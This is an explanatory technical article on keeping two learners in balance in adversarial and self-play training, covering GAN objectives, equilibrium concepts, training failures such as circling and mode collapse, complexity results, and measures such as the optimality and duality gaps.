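# Keeping two competing objectives in balance in adversarial and self-play training

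## Two-player training and what "balance" means

Most machine-learning models learn by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong their outputs are. The formula for the loss stays fixed during training, so a falling loss usually means progress. In two-player training, the formula changes because two models learn at the same time and the loss of each depends on what the other currently does. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a neural network called the generator makes images and another, called the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. When the discriminator improves, the generator's loss rises, even though its images are as good as before.

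Two-player training is attractive because no one can write a formula for "looks like a photograph", but a network can learn to pick out differences between photographs and fakes. As a Princeton lecture chapter, *The Minimax Principle II*, explains, any difference the discriminator finds gives the generator a direction in which to improve. But neither side can learn much without the other, and progress can stop if one becomes much stronger or if the two keep cycling through responses to each other. Engineers therefore talk about keeping the two sides in balance. The problem comes up in image and speech generation, game playing, language models that set themselves reasoning tasks, and safety training, where one model attacks and another defends.

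Researchers use "balance" to mean different things. "Balance gap" has no settled definition, so two papers that report one may have measured largely unrelated quantities. The reason is easiest to see in GANs, because their whole objective fits on one line. GANs are no longer the newest way to generate images, and *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) credits later advances to diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. But the vocabulary of balance developed largely around GANs, and it rests on a few ideas from game theory.

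### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A mathematical game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. In the interview *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, the control theorist Tamer Başar treats this dependence as central, since a player cannot simply optimise her own objective when the other players' choices affect it. For a pair of neural networks, a strategy is one setting of a network's weights, and the payoff is the negative of its loss.

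In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel. For example, two friends may prefer different concerts but want to spend the evening together, so both lose if they end up in different halls. Two models in a general-sum game can succeed or fail together, which models in a zero-sum game cannot do, at least as measured by their own scores.

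A best response is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing its own alone. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *Finding Nash equilibria by minimizing approximate exploitability with learned best responses*, write the gain still open to player $i$ as

$$\delta_i(x) = \sup_{y_i} u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)$$

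Here $x$ is the current pair of strategies, $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $x_{-i}$ is the other player's strategy, and $y_i$ ranges over all the strategies player $i$ could use instead. At a Nash equilibrium, $\delta_i$ is zero for both players. The sum $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ measures the distance from equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game it is the duality gap.

For example, in a biased version of coin matching, a row player and a column player each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The column player pays the row player 2 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails. If the coins differ, the row player pays the column player 1.

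| Payoff to the row player | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 2 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, because one player could always do better by turning its coin over. The players therefore have to randomise, and Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, solve such games by equalising payoffs. The row player will mix heads and tails only if both earn it the same amount on average, since otherwise it would always play the better one. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability $q$. Heads then earns the row player $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$ on average, and tails earns it $-q + (1-q) = 1 - 2q$. The two are equal when $q = 2/5$. The same calculation for the column player shows that the row player must also play heads with probability 2/5.

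So each player shows heads two-fifths of the time. The coins match with probability 4/25 + 9/25, so the row player wins 13 rounds out of 25 on average. Its average payoff is $3 \times 2/5 - 1 = 1/5$ per round.

That 1/5 is the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is an amount that one player can be sure of winning on average and the other can be sure of losing no more than on average. The value need not be zero. Karlin and Peres open their book with a game that one side cannot win. A hider puts one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever she finds. With best play on both sides, she wins an average of 2/3 of a coin per round, so the hider would have to be paid at least that much per round to have a reason to play.

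### The standard GAN objective

In the game that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up, the generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$, which may be real or generated, and outputs $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. One expression drives both:

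$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term averages over real images and is high when $D$ rates them as real. The second averages over generated images and is high when $D$ rates them as fake. Neither term can rise above zero, which $D$ would reach only by classifying every image correctly with complete certainty.

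Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator has no influence on the first term, because real images do not pass through it. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that everything the generator learns about the data reaches it through the discriminator, so when the discriminator is in a bad state, the generator has no other source of information.

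For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. Take one image $x$, and write $a$ for the density of real images at that point and $b$ for the density of generated ones. The discriminator's output $y$ should maximise $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$. Setting the derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

An image three times as likely under the data as under the generator should get 3/4. If the generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones, then $a = b$ everywhere, and the best output is 0.5 for every image. The discriminator can do no better than toss a coin. Putting 0.5 into the objective gives $V = \log\tfrac12 + \log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$. The discriminator's loss is $V$ with its sign reversed, so its loss in an ideal GAN is log 4, about 1.386. (The formula in the *NIPS 2016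 Tutorial* halves each term, which makes the same ideal loss log 2, about 0.693. It is worth checking which convention a paper follows before reading its loss curves.)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the lowest value a generator can reach against an optimal discriminator is $-\log 4$, and that it reaches this value only by matching the data distribution exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

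This zero-sum version is mainly useful for theory. When the discriminator confidently rejects fakes, the gradient of the generator's term is almost zero, so the generator learns very little. The 2014 paper suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The ideal end state is the same, but the two losses no longer sum to zero, so this common form of GAN is a general-sum game.

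### Equal scores, equilibrium and useful signals

The simplest meaning of balance is an even score. *BEGAN* (2017) describes a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The paper calls the two sides "at equilibrium" when the average loss on real images equals the average loss on generated ones. This condition only compares losses, so it is not the same as a Nash equilibrium.

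Game-playing research has its own version. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, wanted a board-game program that would give a human opponent a close match instead of a thrashing. Their first design chose moves to bring the final outcome as near to zero as possible, on the assumption that the opponent plays its best:

$$\min_x \left| \min_y g(x,y) \right|$$

where $g$ is the final score from the program's side, $x$ its strategy and $y$ the opponent's. It lost far too often. Their second design looks for the narrowest available win, and settles for the narrowest loss only when no win or draw is in reach. Either way the program passes up larger wins that it could have had, so it does not play a best response. For a teaching tool that is the whole point, but it is a strange target for a model that is supposed to get stronger.

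In the coin game, an even score can be far from equilibrium. Suppose the row player always shows heads and the column player shows heads one time in three. The row player's average is $\tfrac13 \times 2 - \tfrac23 \times 1 = 0$, so the score is even. But the row player could switch to tails and earn 1/3 a round, and the column player could switch to always showing tails and earn 1. Both are playing badly, and their mistakes cancel. At equilibrium the row player earns 1/5 a round, so a training rule that held the score at zero would keep these players from ever reaching it.

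People understandably confuse the two ideas, because the value of a symmetric game, where the players could swap seats without changing anything, is zero, as Karlin and Peres prove. A chess program that plays a copy of itself and alternates colours is playing such a game. Even then, an even score proves little, because two equally weak copies also split their games. A generator and a discriminator have different tasks, so their game isn't symmetric and the proof doesn't apply to it.

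Closeness to equilibrium is a better-defined target, though it is harder to measure. Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023), in *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, propose a proxy that takes little compute. Their optimality gap is the absolute difference between the discriminator's current loss and its loss in an ideal GAN, which is log 4 for the standard objective. Among GANs with reasonable settings, they found that a smaller gap tends to go with better images. They also note that a standard GAN with every weight set to zero has a gap of exactly zero, because its discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every input, which gives the same loss as an ideal GAN.

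A deeper difficulty is that the equilibrium may not exist. A GAN has one if the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, but practical generators usually work under constraints that rule this out. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) use a simple example to prove that several standard GAN games then have no equilibrium. The data come from a bell curve, and the generator can shift and scale its input noise but cannot make it wide enough to match the data.

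Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 2, and the generator, which can manage at most 1, produces a curve with a standard deviation of 1 centred on the data. The best discriminator outputs 1/3 at the centre, where fakes are common, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, where fakes are rare. Against that discriminator, the generator does better by shifting its curve to one side. The discriminator's best response then changes too, and the game has no equilibrium. This result depends on the constraint. If the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, Farnia and Ozdaglar show that two of the games they study do have an equilibrium. Both are of the Wasserstein type, which scores images without turning the score into a probability.

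They also tested real networks, training three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator alone. At a Nash equilibrium, this further training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six runs the loss fell quickly, and the images lost all their quality. The networks had therefore produced decent images without being at equilibrium, and moving the generator towards a best response ruined those images. This is fairly strong evidence that GANs, at least those of that generation, don't need to reach equilibrium to produce good output.

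The last meaning of balance, and probably the one that matters most to someone watching a training run, is that each side gives the other something to learn from. *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs* (2023), which deals with networks that have had many connections removed, measures how much of the gap between the discriminator's scores for real and fake data a single generator update closes. The paper takes a value below roughly 30% to mean that the generator is too weak to trick the discriminator, and one above roughly 80% to mean that the discriminator is too weak to provide useful information. The target is the broad range in between, which does not require the two sides to be equally strong.

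Goodfellow's publications differ on whether the discriminator and generator need to be balanced. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) warns that the discriminator "must be synchronized well" with the generator, and that updating the generator too many times without updating the discriminator makes the generator produce the same few images. In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow doubts that balance is needed at all. He argues that GANs work by estimating the ratio of real to generated density and that only an optimal discriminator estimates this ratio correctly, so it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator. If the generator's training signal vanishes as a result, he recommends changing the loss rather than weakening the discriminator.

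The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the early warning is about the generator getting ahead, while the later argument defends letting the discriminator get ahead. But the tutorial also acknowledges that extra discriminator steps usually bring no clear improvement, which weakens the view that a stronger discriminator always trains the generator better.

A steady training signal can still reward wrong answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies language models that train on their own tasks, with a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. In one setup, the solver is rewarded for self-consistency, meaning that its answers agree with one another, whether or not they are correct. Giving the proposer access to the true answers made training collapse faster, because the cleaner problems helped the solver reach consistent but wrong answers sooner.

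## Why one side's gain hurts the other, and how training goes wrong

Both players in a GAN learn by gradient descent, the method that trains almost all neural networks. Each step slightly changes a player's weights in the direction that would lower its loss fastest if the other player stayed fixed. But the other player is changing too, and in a zero-sum game it changes in the direction that raises the first player's loss, so the step may not bring the expected improvement.

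Training then tends to fail in one of three ways. The players may circle around the equilibrium without getting closer to it. One may get so far ahead that the other has nothing to learn from. The game may have no equilibrium, or it may have one that no algorithm can find in a reasonable time.

### Circling

The simplest game that shows circling has one number per player:

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

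One player chooses $x$ to try to make the product $xy$ small, while the other chooses $y$ to try to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = 0$, $y = 0$, because when either number is zero, the other player can't change the product.

This looks artificial, but the biased coin game from the previous section is the same game in disguise. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, the row player's average payoff works out as

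$$5\left(p - \tfrac25\right)\left(q - \tfrac25\right) + \tfrac15$$

So if we measure each probability by its distance from 2/5, we get $xy$ again, apart from the factor of 5 and the constant. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) get a game of this type from a Wasserstein GAN by making both the generator and the discriminator linear.

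The slope of $xy$ in the $x$ direction is $y$, and its slope in the $y$ direction is $x$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Suppose they start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. Since $x$ is positive, the second player gains by raising $y$, which goes to 0.1 and then to 0.2. Now that $y$ is positive, the first player gains by lowering $x$, which falls to 0.99 and then 0.97. By the sixteenth step, $x$ is below zero. The second player's large positive $y$ now hurts it, so it has to lower $y$, but by the time $y$ is back down, $x$ is far below zero. Martin and Sandholm (2023) attribute the circling to these reversals in *Computing Equilibria by Minimizing Exploitability with Best-Response Ensembles*. If $x$ moves from just above zero to just below it, the best response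 for $y$ jumps from the highest value allowed to the lowest, and the second player has to relearn its strategy from scratch.

Geometrically, the joint step from the point $(x, y)$ is $\eta(-y, x)$, which is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to that point. A step at right angles can't bring the players any closer. By Pythagoras, it takes them slightly further away:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

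With a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about half a percent, at every step. After 100 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium just over one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started.

Ordinary training does not have this problem, because small enough gradient steps on a single fixed loss always lower it, and a model whose loss keeps falling can't return to an earlier state. In $xy$, no single quantity decreases with both players' steps. Such a quantity is called a potential, and Martin and Sandholm see its absence as the main reason standard gradient methods struggle in games.

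The players spiral outwards at every step size, because the factor in the formula above is always greater than 1. Gidel and colleagues also prove that simultaneous updates always diverge in this game. *The Minimax Principle II* contradicts this by describing the players as orbiting in a circle and spiralling outwards only if the step is too large. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. The distance grows by about 37% per full turn with steps of 0.1, and by about 3% with steps of 0.01. Random noise doesn't cause the spiral either, since these updates contain none.

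The order of the moves makes more difference. Suppose $x$ moves first and $y$ then responds to the new value of $x$, so that the second update becomes $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$. Substituting the new updates shows that

$$x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$$

now stays exactly the same from one round to the next. For a step size of 0.1, the points where this expression has a given value form an ellipse that is almost a circle. Players who start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ stay at a distance of between 0.98 and 1.03 for ever. They still never reach the equilibrium, but they don't fly off either. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that alternating updates with small enough steps stay bounded in every bilinear game, meaning a game whose payoff, like $xy$, is linear in each player's numbers separately. GAN engineers were already updating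 the two networks in turn, while much of the theory dealt with simultaneous steps.

The orbit circles the equilibrium, so the average of its points ends up close to the centre. Gidel and colleagues prove that this average converges for alternating updates and diverges for simultaneous ones. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to games in which the strategies are probabilities. If the equilibrium gives every option some probability, as it does in the coin game, and the steps are small enough, the duality gap of the averaged strategies shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ alternating steps. The known guarantee for simultaneous steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes twice as many alternating steps, or four times as many simultaneous ones. These guarantees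 don't carry over to neural networks, because averaging networks' weights does not generally average their outputs.

The game $xy$ is also an unusually hard case because its payoff has no curvature in $x$ or $y$ alone. If the payoff is instead $xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$, the added terms slightly penalize each player for moving away from zero, whatever the other does. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the squared distance from zero is then multiplied by 0.9901 at each step. After 100 steps the players are at 0.61 times their original distance, so they spiral inwards instead of outwards. How much real networks circle therefore depends on how strongly the two sides interact compared with how much each side's own losses curve. Extragradient methods, in which each player looks one step ahead before moving, spiral inwards even in the plain game $xy$.

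### One side gets too far ahead

A generator learns by following the slope of the discriminator's output, so it stops learning if that slope disappears. How easily this happens depends partly on the generator's loss function.

The last operation in a discriminator turns a raw score $s$, called the logit, into a probability $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The original loss has the generator minimise $\log(1-D)$ for its fakes. The non-saturating loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice, has it minimise $-\log D$. As the slope of $D$ with respect to $s$ is $D(1-D)$, the chain rule gives

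$$\frac{d}{ds}\log(1-D) = -D, \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\left(-\log D\right) = -(1-D)$$

Both slopes are negative, so either loss trains the generator to raise the score, but the strength of the push is very different:

| Discriminator's output for a fake | Size of slope, original loss | Size of slope, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

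With the original loss, the generator gets the weakest signal when its images are worst, which is why the loss is called saturating. With the non-saturating loss, the signal fades only once the fakes pass as real.

These numbers cover only the first step. The signal must still pass back from the score to the image, and from the image to the generator's weights. If small changes to a fake image don't change the score, the generator learns nothing under either loss. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) is the classic analysis of this problem.

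A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 colour image, which is 12,288 numbers, so its outputs can fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably also lie on a thin sheet, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is static. Two thin sheets in a large space barely overlap, just as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists, and that its slope is zero almost everywhere on both sheets. This discriminator classifies everything correctly but gives the generator no direction in which to improve. This is true however close the sheets are, so a generator whose images are almost right gets the same score as one that produces static.

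Their experiment suggests this happens in practice. They trained a DCGAN, a standard image GAN of the time, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by a factor of at least 100,000 within 4,000 discriminator updates.

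With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew instead, except when the GAN had already converged. It also became noisier, and following it made the images noticeably worse in every case. Arjovsky and Bottou offer a theoretical explanation in which the discriminator's small errors dominate the gradient so completely that its variance is infinite. The proof assumes that the errors in the discriminator's output and in its slope are independent, which they admit is too strong. The measurements don't depend on that assumption, though. They are awkward for Goodfellow's advice in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, which was to let the discriminator get ahead and change the loss if the signal vanished. Changing the loss does bring the signal back, but it may not be a signal worth following. (Many later GANs keep the discriminator's slope under control, for example with gradient penalties, so these results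 apply less directly to them.)

A similar loss of signal occurs in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. A common way to train a language model on problems with checkable answers is to have it attempt each problem several times, score each attempt 1 or 0, and compare each score with the group's average. If one attempt out of eight is right, the average is 1/8. The right attempt then gets a credit of 7/8 and each wrong one gets −1/8. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. For a success rate of $p$, the share of such uniform groups is $(1-p)^8 + p^8$:

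| Success rate | Groups with eight identical scores |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

So a task-setter that sets very hard or very easy problems deprives the solver of training signal almost as thoroughly as a perfect discriminator deprives a generator. Unlike the generator, the solver can recover some of the signal with more computation. At a 1% success rate, increasing the attempts per problem from eight to 64 reduces the share of uniform groups from 92% to about 53%.

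An opponent that is too weak causes a different problem. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, the generator has no slope to follow. Once the discriminator has learned a little, there is a slope, but following it may lead the generator to exploit what the discriminator hasn't learned. For example, if the discriminator has learned what a convincing 7 looks like and not much else, a generator of handwritten digits can do well by producing only 7s. This is mode collapse, in which a learner narrows to a few outputs that work. The discriminator will eventually learn to reject the generator's 7s, but the generator can then switch to another digit, and the cycle starts again.

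In *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs*, Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues (2022) prove something similar for a very small GAN. The real data consist of two slightly similar patterns. With ordinary gradient steps, one network learns much faster than the other at any reasonable learning rates, and the generator produces only a blend of the two patterns. If the training rule rescales every gradient to the same length, the networks learn at a similar speed. The generator then learns each pattern right after the discriminator does, so it ends up producing both. The proof assumes a linear generator, so it doesn't carry over to large networks. But it shows that a difference in speed can be enough to cause mode collapse, even when both networks can learn both patterns.

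Sometimes the discriminator is too small. *The Minimax Principle II* gives a theoretical result about a generator that can only reproduce a finite set of memorised real images. If the set is large enough, no discriminator below a certain size can tell the generator's output from the full variety of real images, even with more training data. The set size needed depends on the discriminator, not on how varied the real images are. The opposite problem is that a huge discriminator can distinguish two samples from the same distribution, because it picks up on which examples each sample happens to contain.

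Mode collapse can happen even when the discriminator is strong. Arjovsky and Bottou work out what a generator with the non-saturating loss minimises when the discriminator is optimal and the real and generated distributions overlap. One term penalises fake-looking images extremely heavily but barely penalises leaving out whole categories of real ones. A second term has the wrong sign and pushes the two distributions apart. They suggest that this is why GANs, when they train stably, tend to make good-looking images with too little variety.

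### No stable target

So far the players have had an equilibrium to aim for. Classical theory guarantees one for convex-concave games, provided each player chooses from a closed and bounded range of strategies. In a convex-concave game, with the opponent held still, the payoff curves upwards like a bowl (or is flat) for the player minimising it, and downwards like a dome (or is flat) for the player maximising it. The only problem in these games is reaching the equilibrium. A neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, has many hills and valleys, so the guarantee does not apply.

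It takes very little for an equilibrium to disappear. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example

$$\min_{x \in [0,1]} \max_{y \in [0,1]} (x-y)^2$$

The first player does best by setting $x$ equal to $y$, and the second does best by moving $y$ as far from $x$ as possible. No pair of numbers is stable, because the second player gains by moving away whenever $x = y$, and the first gains by matching $y$ whenever they differ.

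Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example of $\sin(x+y)$, where $x$ and $y$ can be any numbers. This function does not even have a local equilibrium, a point from which neither player gains by a small move. Where the function is at its maximum, the minimising player can lower it by moving in either direction, and where it is at its minimum, the maximising player can raise it. Everywhere in between, the function slopes, so both players can gain by a small move.

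In both examples, the players cannot randomise. If the second player in the first game could toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, the first player's best choice would be $x = 1/2$, and neither player could then do better by changing strategy. But GAN training normally produces one generator and one discriminator, each with a single setting of its weights, so they cannot randomise in this way.

Jin and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for GANs because it assumes that the players move at the same time. In the standard formulation of a GAN, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. The natural solution is then the generator that does best against the strongest response, which they call a global minimax point. Such a point always exists if the payoff is continuous and both ranges of strategies are closed and bounded. In the copying game, the first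 player should choose $x = 1/2$, which limits the second player to a payoff of 1/4. If the second player had to move first, the first player would copy it exactly and the payoff would fall from 1/4 to 0. However, finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so there is almost certainly no algorithm that finds one quickly in every case.

Farnia and Ozdaglar reach a similar conclusion by studying GANs. Their games without an equilibrium, described in the previous section, require a generator too limited to match the data. A generator that could match the training data exactly would restore the equilibrium, but they point out that it would be of little use because it would only have memorised its training examples. They propose a weaker condition called a proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator adjust to each change in the generator but penalises large adjustments. They prove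 that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN satisfies this condition.

Another option, considered by Daskalakis and colleagues, is to settle for an approximate local equilibrium, a point from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Such points always exist if the payoff is smooth and the moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, roughly because a path with one end must have another. But the path may be extremely long, and no one knows a shortcut that always works. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game belongs to the same class.

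The 2020 proof has an important limitation. It relies on constraints that tie the players together, so that the moves open to one depend on where the other is. A GAN has no such constraints, since the discriminator's weights do not restrict the generator's. Three papers from 2026 deal with the more realistic case in which each player has its own separate range:

| Result | What it covers | What it proves |
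|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Many numbers per player | Finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-hard |
| May 2026 | Many numbers per player | The number of queries can grow exponentially |
| October 2026 | One number per player | High precision is already expensive |

The first is *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* by Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026). Earlier hardness proofs for games had one player imitate the other, which doesn't work when the payoffs are exactly opposed, because the imitated player then gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combine two hard problems so that every solution of the game solves at least one of them. They connect the result to circling. Finding the point where ordinary gradient descent stops is easier, in their terms, because the loss acts as a potential that keeps falling, and a game between two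 opposed players has no such potential.

PPAD-hardness leaves open the possibility of a fast algorithm for the whole class. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) rules one out for any method that learns about the game only by querying the payoff and its gradients at chosen points, as gradient training does. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between them. By contrast, when training a single network with a smooth loss, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough to find a point where the loss is flat to within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. A polynomial number is also enough in a game where only one side's problem is badly behaved.

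*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even when each player controls only a single number between 0 and 1. In the worst case, any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries to find a point where gradient steps barely move either player, within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. Every two extra decimal places of precision multiply the minimum number of queries by about ten. In convex-concave games, the number of queries grows far more slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

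These are all worst-case results about payoffs that mathematicians built to be difficult. They rule out a general method guaranteed to bring any two networks into balance with a reasonable amount of computation. They don't show that any particular GAN is hard to train, and many GANs train well.

The usual reply is that good samples don't require an exact equilibrium, and there is fairly good evidence for this. The successful GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested were not at an equilibrium. Jelassi and colleagues trained a DCGAN on small photographs with many different pairs of learning rates. The best images came from runs in which the discriminator's learning rate was 0.1 to 1 times the generator's, and these runs did not converge. As the discriminator's rate rose relative to the generator's, training came closer to an equilibrium and the images got worse. An overly fast discriminator could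 have caused both effects, so this doesn't prove that equilibrium itself is harmful. But it does show that a GAN that has converged doesn't necessarily produce good images.

The reply works for image generators partly because engineers discard the discriminator after training, so the generator no longer faces an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. It is less convincing for a poker program or a language model trained to resist attacks, because these will face new opponents after training that can exploit any remaining distance from equilibrium.

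## Measuring how far the two sides are from balance

The two networks' training losses are a poor guide to how far the networks are from balance, because each loss depends on an opponent that is also changing. If the discriminator lowers its output for the same fakes from 0.5 to 0.1, the generator's non-saturating loss rises from 0.69 to 2.30, even though the generator hasn't changed.

Real loss curves are just as hard to read, because no single shape indicates success. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, trained a small GAN on points clustered around a ring. In healthy runs, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both levelled off. But the losses behaved similarly in runs that collapsed or diverged, and the diverging runs had lower average losses than the healthy ones. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence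 Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) show the opposite pattern in a healthy Wasserstein GAN trained on small photographs, with the generator's loss falling and the discriminator's rising.

The usual alternative is to judge the output. To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), researchers run real and generated images through a network trained to recognise objects, then compare the averages and spread of the features it extracts. A lower FID means better images. But a suitable recognition network may not exist for other kinds of data. Hazimeh and Ponomareva also report that one evaluation could take more than 15 minutes on a GPU. FID measures only the generator's output, so it doesn't show how the two sides compare.

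Researchers developed most of the alternative measures for GANs between 2018 and 2023 and tested them mainly on toy data and small images, often using FID to evaluate the results.

### The optimality gap

The cheapest measure is the optimality gap. If $\hat V$ is the discriminator's current loss and $V^*$ is its loss in an ideal GAN, the gap is

$$|\hat V - V^*|$$

Since training computes the discriminator's loss anyway, the gap costs almost nothing. The ideal loss depends on the type of GAN:

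| Type of GAN | Discriminator's loss, averaged over images | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $-\log D(\text{real}) - \log(1 - D(\text{fake}))$ | log 4, about 1.386 |
| Least-squares | $(D(\text{real}) - 1)^2 + D(\text{fake})^2$ | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein | $D(\text{fake}) - D(\text{real})$ | 0 |

In an ideal GAN, the discriminator has no basis for scoring real and generated images differently. If a least-squares discriminator gives every image the score $y$, its loss is $(y-1)^2 + y^2$, which is smallest at $y = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. The Wasserstein loss is the difference between the average scores of real and generated images, so in an ideal GAN it is zero whatever the scores are.

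For example, a standard discriminator that gives every real image 0.6 and every fake 0.4 has a loss of $-2\log 0.6$, or 1.02, so the gap is 0.36. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the gap grows to 1.18.

Hazimeh and Ponomareva tested the measure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each of three types of GAN (non-saturating, least-squares and Wasserstein), they trained 100 models, each with a random combination of settings such as the learning rate. For all three types, the gap and FID had a moderate to strong positive rank correlation, meaning that they tended to put the runs in a similar order.

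Many of the Wasserstein runs failed, with an FID above 5, and the researchers replaced them with runs that had worked. The correlation therefore shows that the gap can rank working Wasserstein GANs, but not that it can identify a failed one.

Gaps are also hard to compare between types of GAN. After tuning, the average gap on MNIST was 0.022 for non-saturating GANs and 2.143 for Wasserstein GANs, yet the Wasserstein GANs had a slightly better FID (1.1 against 1.4). Wasserstein scores have no natural scale, and multiplying every score by ten multiplies the gap by ten.

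The biggest weakness of this measure is that an untrained network can have a gap of zero, as Hazimeh and Ponomareva's all-zero GAN does. The same happens in a Wasserstein GAN whenever the discriminator gives every image the same score. In a least-squares GAN, a discriminator that outputs 0 for every image has a loss of 1 and a gap of 0.5, but one that always outputs 0.5 has a gap of zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if there is other evidence that the discriminator has learned something.

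Taking the absolute value also hides which side is ahead. A standard discriminator's loss is below log 4 when it can tell real images from fakes, and above log 4 when it does worse than always answering 0.5. Controllers that use this measure to adjust the learning rate need to keep the sign of the difference.

### The duality gap

A current loss can match its ideal value by accident, so a more reliable measure has to consider what each player could achieve by changing its strategy. The duality gap does this for zero-sum games. If the generator $G$ tries to lower the payoff $V$ and the discriminator $D$ tries to raise it, the gap is

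$$\text{DG}(D, G) = \max_{D'} V(D', G) - \min_{G'} V(D, G')$$

The first term is the payoff if the discriminator switches to its best response while the generator stays fixed. The second is the payoff if only the generator switches. At a Nash equilibrium both terms equal the current payoff, so the gap is zero.

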